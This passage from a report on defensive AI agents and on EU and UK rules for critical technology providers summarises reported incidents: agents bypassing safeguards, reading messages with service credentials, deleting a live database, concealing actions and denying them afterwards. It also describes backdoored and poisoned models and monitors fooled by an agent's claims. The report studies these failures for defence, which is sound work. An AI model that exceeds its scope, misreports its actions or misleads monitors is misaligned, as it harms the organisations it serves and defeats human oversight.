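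The experiment's main weakness is that Astra may have detected the simulation and behaved differently because of it. If so, 29.2% could be too high for real conditions. AISI still considers the behaviour concerning, and Anthropic's incidents support that concern because Mythos 5 also described its surroundings as simulated when they were real.

OpenAI, by contrast, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its system card reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on the company's own coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks. The flagged cases included using a service credential to read workplace messages and changing a deployment script to bypass a safeguard.

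Both results can be true, because a model may behave better in routine work and worse when it faces a difficult attack task. The coding result is probably more relevant to most defenders. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, so a company that gave its agent 200 such tasks a day would see roughly 46 flags a year. OpenAI ran the test on its own product and a flag does not prove harm, but even a much lower rate would justify keeping a record of what the agent does.

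An agent's own account of its actions is not a good enough record. In July, AISI found that every model it tested sometimes took prohibited or out-of-scope actions in its cyber tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that this happened in 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview, and that models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards.

### From offensive tests to defensive products

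Most of these results come from tests that differ from a company's security operations in several ways.

| | Offensive tests | Defensive agent in use |
|---|---|---|
| Main instruction | Break into a system | Detect, stop or repair |
| Provider's filters | Off | Usually on, but sometimes relaxed for vetted defenders |
| Access at the start | Often a separate machine with few or no passwords | Logs from across the organisation, and sometimes control of accounts, computers or code |
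| Difficulty | Very hard, occasionally impossible | Mostly routine, with some hard cases |
| Who suffers from an error | Usually nobody, if the isolation works | The owner, its staff and its customers |

The first two differences suggest the tests overstate the danger. An agent told to attack something already has permission for most of the steps in an attack and only has to notice that the target is wrong, while an agent told to sort alerts would have to start attacking on its own. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack. It also found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three main incidents, and that the automatic approval checks in Claude Code would have blocked two of them.

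But some defenders, such as members of OpenAI's trusted-access programme and Glasswing members with Mythos 5, use models with fewer filters. They may also ask the model to attack their own systems to find weaknesses, which is close to the tasks in the tests. AISI itself warns about agents in "privileged-access" settings.

The other reason for concern is the privileges that defensive agents hold. In a test, an agent usually has to break in before it can do damage, but a company may give its defensive agent permission to disable accounts, disconnect servers and change code so that it can respond quickly. If that agent exceeds its task, it can do harm with valid credentials, and its actions may look like normal administration. For example, an agent told to remove every trace of an intruder might delete records that investigators need, and one told to reduce the number of open alerts might change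 the rule that produces them.

Tight permissions limit this kind of damage, but they may become less reliable as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's well-protected simulated network after starting without any log-in details, and that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The UK's NCSC cautioned that this does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and the simulated network had no security team to respond. AISI also found that a mistake in the network's set-up had given the models a better starting position than intended. A company that restricts its own agent could make a similar mistake, so it should test the restrictions.

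### Deliberate sabotage

An agent that sabotages its work would be harder to deal with than one that exceeds its task, because a saboteur would choose when to act and try to avoid notice. A defensive agent could commit sabotage just by ignoring an alert, which would look like an ordinary error.

The direct evidence is limited but reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed instances. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its own four incidents, and no attempt to evade oversight. The agent in AISI's incident did hide its actions, but it hid them from the maintainer it was trying to deceive, to further the task AISI had set.

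Public incidents provide evidence of AI agents causing harm without permission, but none shows a defensive tool in ordinary use sabotaging its owner. In August, AISI saw no clear indication of similar unsanctioned activity outside testing. This still seems to hold in early December, although more incidents have been reported. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, the law firm Lowenstein wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. By late October, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot had also disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents, according to The Indian Express. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics website.

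The closest parallels in ordinary use are accidents with coding agents. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to make no changes. The customer noticed the missing data, but an attack that a triage agent wrongly dismissed might go unnoticed for months, and investigators who found it would struggle to tell sabotage from a mistake. The absence of known cases of sabotage is therefore weaker evidence against subtle sabotage than against obvious sabotage.

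For a company with a limited budget, agents that exceed their task are the more urgent problem. A log that the agent cannot alter and regular checks of the alerts it closed would help with either problem.

### Planted triggers

When someone plants a trigger in a model, the hostile intent comes from that person, not the model. In the 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues used models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. They tried to remove the trigger with three standard kinds of safety training: showing the models good examples, rewarding good behaviour, and finding prompts that produced bad behaviour and training it away.

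The trigger survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. The third method sometimes trained a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose, so their experiment shows that such a trigger would be difficult to remove but does not show that any commercial model has one.

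An outsider might be able to plant a trigger in a model by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

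In the main experiments, the trigger only made a model produce gibberish. Teaching a model to overlook one attacker while otherwise behaving normally could take more documents, and frontier models are much larger than the ones trained in these experiments. Developers also filter their data and train models further before release. Still, the result removes a reason to think that size alone protects a model.

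Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that adapts a model to a purpose. This could matter for specialised security models such as Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, because developers train them on security writing and attackers can publish malware reports and technical articles.

Detection of models with hidden triggers has improved since 2024. Later that year, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a simple classifier, reading a model's internal activity, could predict with high accuracy when such a model was about to misbehave. In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft presented a scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger, so the user doesn't need to know the trigger. The scanner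 needs access to the model's internals, so a customer can use it on an open-weight model but not on a hosted one. Both methods worked on triggers that researchers had planted, which may be easier to find than triggers designed to avoid detection.

### When layers of defence share a blind spot

Security teams commonly add layers of protection so that one catches what another misses. They increasingly use AI for several of these layers. In a UK Government trial of frontier models for cyber defence, for instance, one team ran each public code repository through a chain of AI steps designed to challenge one another.

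A second AI check adds less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, 10 in 1,000 harmful actions get past both. If the second check misses half of what the first one misses, 50 in 1,000 get through. The second check still helps, but a manager who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of five.

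Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so customers who buy the best models may get less variety than they expect.

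These were mostly general knowledge questions, but the coding benchmarks described earlier show a similar pattern. The six tasks that Claude Code never solved securely in five attempts account for nearly all of its insecure results. If its failures had been random, it would almost never have failed the same task all five times.

Using different models helps, but less than one might hope, because their errors often coincide. If the six agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark had succeeded independently, we would expect all six to fail on about 107 of the 450 tasks, but they all failed on 252. This is partly because some tasks are harder than others. Writing code also differs from reviewing it, so these figures do not directly measure how often an AI reviewer would miss another model's flaw.

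A monitor can also adopt a mistaken belief from the agent it watches. Anthropic tested monitors that read an agent's written reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the company's other main incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because they accepted the agent's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. The company's newer live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught these behaviours in its tests. A company can reduce the problem by having some monitors judge only the agent's actions, not its explanations.

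The most independent layer of defense may be one that does not use a language model. In AISI's incident, general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and a human maintainer rejected the malicious code. A network rule that blocks every unapproved address also does not depend on an agent's reasoning, though someone still has to set it up correctly and check that it works.

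## Regulating dependence on technology providers: the EU's DORA and the UK regime

In most industries, organisations can choose whether to prepare for losing an AI tool, but EU banks and insurers have been legally required to do some of this preparation since January 2025, when the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) took effect. DORA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) applies to most of the EU's roughly 22,000 financial firms. Legislators adopted it before many banks used large language models, but its definition of a technology service seems broad enough to include a hosted model.

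### What a bank has to do

A bank must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and give it to its regulator on request. This directly addresses hidden dependencies because the bank has to write them down, but the register may still miss some. For example, a bank that buys a code scanner from a security company will list that company, but not necessarily the developer of the AI model inside the scanner.

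Most of the stricter duties apply only when a service supports a "critical or important function", which is, broadly, one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, services or ability to meet its licence conditions.

Before signing a contract for such a service, the bank must assess concentration risk under Article 29. It has to consider whether it could easily replace the provider and whether it already relies on the same provider, or a closely connected one, for other important services. If the provider is outside the EU, the bank must also consider how effectively that country enforces the law. Article 29 does not limit concentration, so the bank can still sign the contract after weighing the alternatives.

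The contract must let the bank and its regulators inspect the provider. The provider must warn the bank of anything that could materially affect the service, and must keep providing the service for a transition period if the contract ends.

Article 28 of DORA requires the bank to have an exit plan, test it and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the bank would move the work to another provider or do it itself. The bank remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations, whoever does the work.

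### How EU authorities oversee critical providers

Each bank can see only its own contracts, so DORA also gives a role to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and financial markets. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they first collected the firms' registers and then used them to assess which providers were critical.

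Under the criteria in Article 31, the authorities consider how many financial firms use a provider, how large and interconnected those firms are, and how hard the provider would be to replace. They also count indirect reliance through subcontractors. An AI developer could therefore qualify even if banks used its model only inside other companies' products, provided the registers showed the connection.

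Each critical provider has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. The overseer can demand documents, question staff, inspect premises and recommend changes, including changes to how the provider releases updates. CrowdStrike's process for releasing updates was the main weakness behind the scale of its outage.

If a provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it would pay up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. That is roughly 0.5% of its annual turnover, which a large vendor could probably afford.

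The overseer cannot impose this penalty on a provider for rejecting a recommendation. The provider has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it will not, and the overseer can publicly name a provider whose explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or stop using the service. If the service is a defensive AI tool, the order would remove protection the bank relies on, though regulators must give banks time to carry out their exit plans.

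### The 19 providers on the EU list

The authorities published their first list in November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP, Accenture, Equinix and Bloomberg. The list still had 19 names in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). DORA requires an annual update, but no revised list seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

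The list contains no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and no specialist security vendor, such as CrowdStrike. The overseers therefore could not send CrowdStrike a recommendation about its updates.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI models and security services, so some defensive AI tools may come under oversight through them. But the overseers focus mainly on services that support critical or important functions. If a bank uses Anthropic's model through Amazon's cloud, the overseer can ask Amazon about that arrangement, but cannot inspect Anthropic the way it could inspect a designated provider.

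### The UK and US approaches

In the UK, the Treasury decides which providers are "critical third parties". Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, it can designate a provider only if the provider's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury (2024) describes the regime as targeted at the services a provider sells to the financial sector.

The provider can object before the Treasury decides. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* explains that the Treasury then has three months to make its final decision and must tell the provider which of its services are "material". More detailed rules apply to those services.

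The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee the designated providers. EIN Presswire's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026), which reproduces the regulators' announcement, states that providers must manage risks to their critical services, test how they would cope with severe disruption, and communicate openly with regulators and customers, especially during major incidents. Business News Wales' *UK Financial System Strengthened With New Safeguards for Major Technology Providers* (2026) adds that the regulators can write and enforce rules specifically for these providers.

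The Treasury designated Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as critical third parties in July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. The services these five provide include investment software, financial data and payments. As with the EU's designations, none of the nine firms is a stand-alone AI developer or a specialist security vendor.

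The United States has no comparable public list. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 allows federal regulators to examine a company that performs certain services for a bank, much as if the bank performed them itself. The Act's examples include sorting cheques and bookkeeping, so it is less clear how far it covers a company that only supplies an AI model. Regulators also advise banks, in non-binding guidance, to plan for the end of a supplier relationship.

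| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates critical providers | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury | No equivalent public designation |
| Providers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 | None |
| Stand-alone AI developers or specialist security vendors | None | None | Not applicable |
| What regulators can do | Inspect, recommend changes and impose penalties for obstruction | Gather information, assess resilience and enforce rules | Examine some companies that serve banks |

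### A hosted model disabled on a Friday evening

Suppose an EU bank uses a hosted American model to scan its code for security flaws. At 11 pm on a Friday, the provider switches the model off to comply with a US government order, as Anthropic did in June. The model is unavailable for 19 days.

The bank's duties before the outage depend on whether code scanning supports a critical or important function. If the scanner only adds comments that developers may ignore, the bank could reasonably decide that it does not support one. The bank would then have to list the contract but would not need an exit plan for it. If nothing can go live in the payment system without a scan, the case for classifying scanning as support for a critical or important function is much stronger, because losing the model could also delay an urgent security fix.

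A bank has some incentive to choose the lighter classification because it means less work. Security tools may be especially easy to classify this way, because customers can usually still make payments when a scanner fails. The table assumes the bank chose the stricter classification.

| Duty | When it applies | How much it helps in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Register the contract | Before | Staff can quickly see which services used the provider |
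| Assess concentration and the provider's country | Before signing | May reveal the risk, but does not prevent the purchase |
| Agree on a transition period | Before signing | Probably no help, because the provider has to obey the order |
| Write and test an exit plan | Before | Helps if the test allowed for a sudden shutdown |
| Record and classify the incident | From Friday night | Helps the bank decide how serious the outage is |
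| Notify the regulator | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | Lets the regulator warn others |

The European Union regulation also calls for standards on testing continuity plans, and these must consider political risks in a provider's country where relevant. Following this closely would have meant practising for something like the June order. A bank that tested only an orderly handover with a few months' notice might have passed and still been unprepared for it.

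The outage alone probably would not count as a major incident. The bank would consider how many customers the outage affected, how long it lasted, whether the bank lost data and how much money it cost. If customers noticed nothing and the bank lost no data, it might have nothing to report. A hundred banks could therefore lose the same scanner on the same night without notifying regulators. Regulators could use the registers to see how many banks relied on the model, but only if the banks had recorded it.

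DORA requires a bank to be able to leave a provider without disrupting its business, breaking the rules or harming the continuity and quality of its services to customers. An exit plan that named only an equally good replacement would fail if nobody sold one, but DORA doesn't require the replacement to be equal. A weaker scanner could meet the requirement, although a flaw it missed might harm customers months later.

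The plan therefore has to set out how the bank would get the same work done without an equivalent model. The bank could use an older model, run conventional scanning software on every change, and have people review the riskiest changes.

To see whether that would be enough, suppose (with invented figures) that the bank makes 90 high-risk code changes a week and its staff can review 60. Over 19 days, about 80 changes would go unreviewed. If 40 of each week's 90 changes are new features that can wait, staff can review the other 50 and 10 of the features. The backlog still reaches about 80, but it contains only new features, which the bank can scan when the model is available again. The exit plan works in this example because someone decided beforehand which changes could wait.

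A plan for intrusion detection could not rely on postponing work, so it would need enough people or other tools to handle live alerts from the first night.

Other technology is easier to replace than AI models. Form3, a payments company, runs its services on several clouds so that payments continue if one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026). A payment program should give the same result on each cloud, whereas two AI models may find different flaws in the same code.

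### What financial authorities have said about AI providers

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates work on financial risks among the G20 countries, warned in November 2024 that heavy reliance on a few AI suppliers could become a source of systemic risk. In an October 2025 report on how authorities could monitor this reliance, it found that most were at an early stage and lacked data. The lack of data is a serious limitation because authorities can designate an AI provider as critical only if they know who depends on it.

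The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also noted in April 2025 that a disruption at an AI provider could affect the whole financial system if many firms relied on that provider and could not quickly switch. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common providers of AI models accounted for 44% of all the model providers that firms named. The survey covered every use of AI, so the share for security tools may be quite different.

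Parliament's Treasury Committee went further in January 2026 and recommended designating the AI and cloud providers that are critical to finance. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the July designations but thought the government might later need to add specific AI firms. The November additions included no AI firms.

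The European Supervisory Authorities' autumn 2026 risk update warned about dependence on technology providers outside the European Economic Area and about growing cyber risks from advanced AI models, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis' *Χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026). These concerns conflict when banks use AI for defence. The strongest models may help a bank withstand attacks from other models, but many come from the foreign providers the authorities worry about.

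### Slow designation

The EU authorities published their list of critical providers ten months after DORA took effect. The UK took more than 18 months. Its rules came into force on 1 January 2025 but apply to a provider only after it has been designated (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026), so until then they bound no one.

This is slow compared with the market for AI tools. The EU list relied on registers that firms submitted in spring 2025, about a year before Project Glasswing began. A bank could adopt a new model, come to depend on it and lose access to it before the next list appeared. The trade publication A-Team Insight called the list a milestone with "a light footprint" that mainly confirmed what capital-markets firms expected.

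Banks' duties apply whether or not regulators have designated a provider as critical. A bank needs an exit plan for any service that supports a critical function, even if the provider is a start-up unknown to regulators. Designating providers slowly also has some advantages, since a popular AI product may disappear within a year and regulators have limited staff. But only oversight of the provider can find weaknesses that customers cannot see. Before the Microsoft key theft, for example, no customer could have discovered from its own contract that Microsoft had stopped replacing its signing keys.

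The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed about a third of technology failures to third parties, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). A count of failures may understate the importance of large providers, since a single failure at one of them can affect many banks.

### Whether compliance favours large vendors

Rules meant to manage concentration could increase it, because audits burden small vendors more than large ones. A large vendor can employ a department to answer banks' questions and host their inspectors, while a small security company may have nobody to spare. Suppose each bank's annual audit takes up €20,000 of a vendor's staff time. A start-up with 30 bank customers and €5 million in revenue would spend €600,000 a year on audits, or 12% of its revenue. For a vendor with €50 billion in revenue, the same 30 audits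 would cost about 0.001% of revenue.

DORA includes measures to limit this. Banks can pool their audits, so that one audit serves many customers. Even if a shared audit cost three times as much as a single one, the start-up would spend €60,000, or 1.2% of its revenue. Banks must also apply the rules in proportion to the risk, and designated providers pay oversight fees in proportion to their turnover. These measures should help, but a cautious bank may still prefer a familiar vendor whose contract already contains the right terms.

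Designation under DORA could become an advantage for a provider, because banks might treat it as a mark of quality even though it only means that the provider's failure would be serious. DORA lets providers apply to be designated, which suggests legislators expected some to want it.

Small AI developers may also choose to sell through Amazon, Google or Microsoft and let those companies handle much of the compliance work. This would make the developers' models easier to buy, but the banks using them would depend on both the developer and the same few cloud providers.

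### Limited power over foreign providers and governments

EU overseers can inspect a provider's premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the host country's authorities do not object. To compensate, DORA bars banks from using a critical foreign provider unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts that this requirement will give regulators much control over American cloud companies.

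Even full access to the provider would not have prevented the June shutdown, because Anthropic was obeying a US government order that no EU or UK regulator can cancel. A penalty would be pointless if the company could avoid it only by breaking US law.

This is a fair criticism of relying on provider oversight, but not of the exit plan, which can work whatever caused the outage. A fallback tested against a sudden foreign order would have helped a bank in June more than anything else DORA requires. The concentration assessment could also lead a bank to keep an open-weight model on its own machines or sign a contract with a European developer, though DORA can't make a European model as capable as the one the bank has lost.

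### Extending the rules beyond finance

Hospitals and power companies can depend on the same AI providers as banks, but DORA and the UK regime cover only finance. DORA attributes its oversight of cloud providers to the lack of an EU-wide authority for all sectors. Finance was a practical place to start because banks already had experienced regulators and were used to inspections.

Other industries may benefit indirectly. If an overseer persuades Microsoft to release updates more carefully, a hospital using the same service gets the safer updates too. But a hospital would gain nothing from a bank's exit plan, and the UK regulators can oversee only the services that providers sell to financial firms.

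Some recent changes extend the rules within the financial sector. In September 2026, the European Banking Authority issued guidelines that apply similar requirements to suppliers of non-technology services. Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) notes that the guidelines include exit strategies for critical functions and encourage firms to combine their registers of technology and non-technology services.

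The EU's NIS 2 directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage risks from their suppliers. It also covers many cloud and security companies directly. But it lacks DORA's detailed duty to write and test an exit plan for each important technology service.

The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, comes closer to extending the financial model. It proposes letting regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, including energy, transport, water and healthcare. An AI company that protected many hospitals could in principle be designated. The hospitals would still need money and staff for a fallback, and hospitals usually have far less of both to spare than banks.
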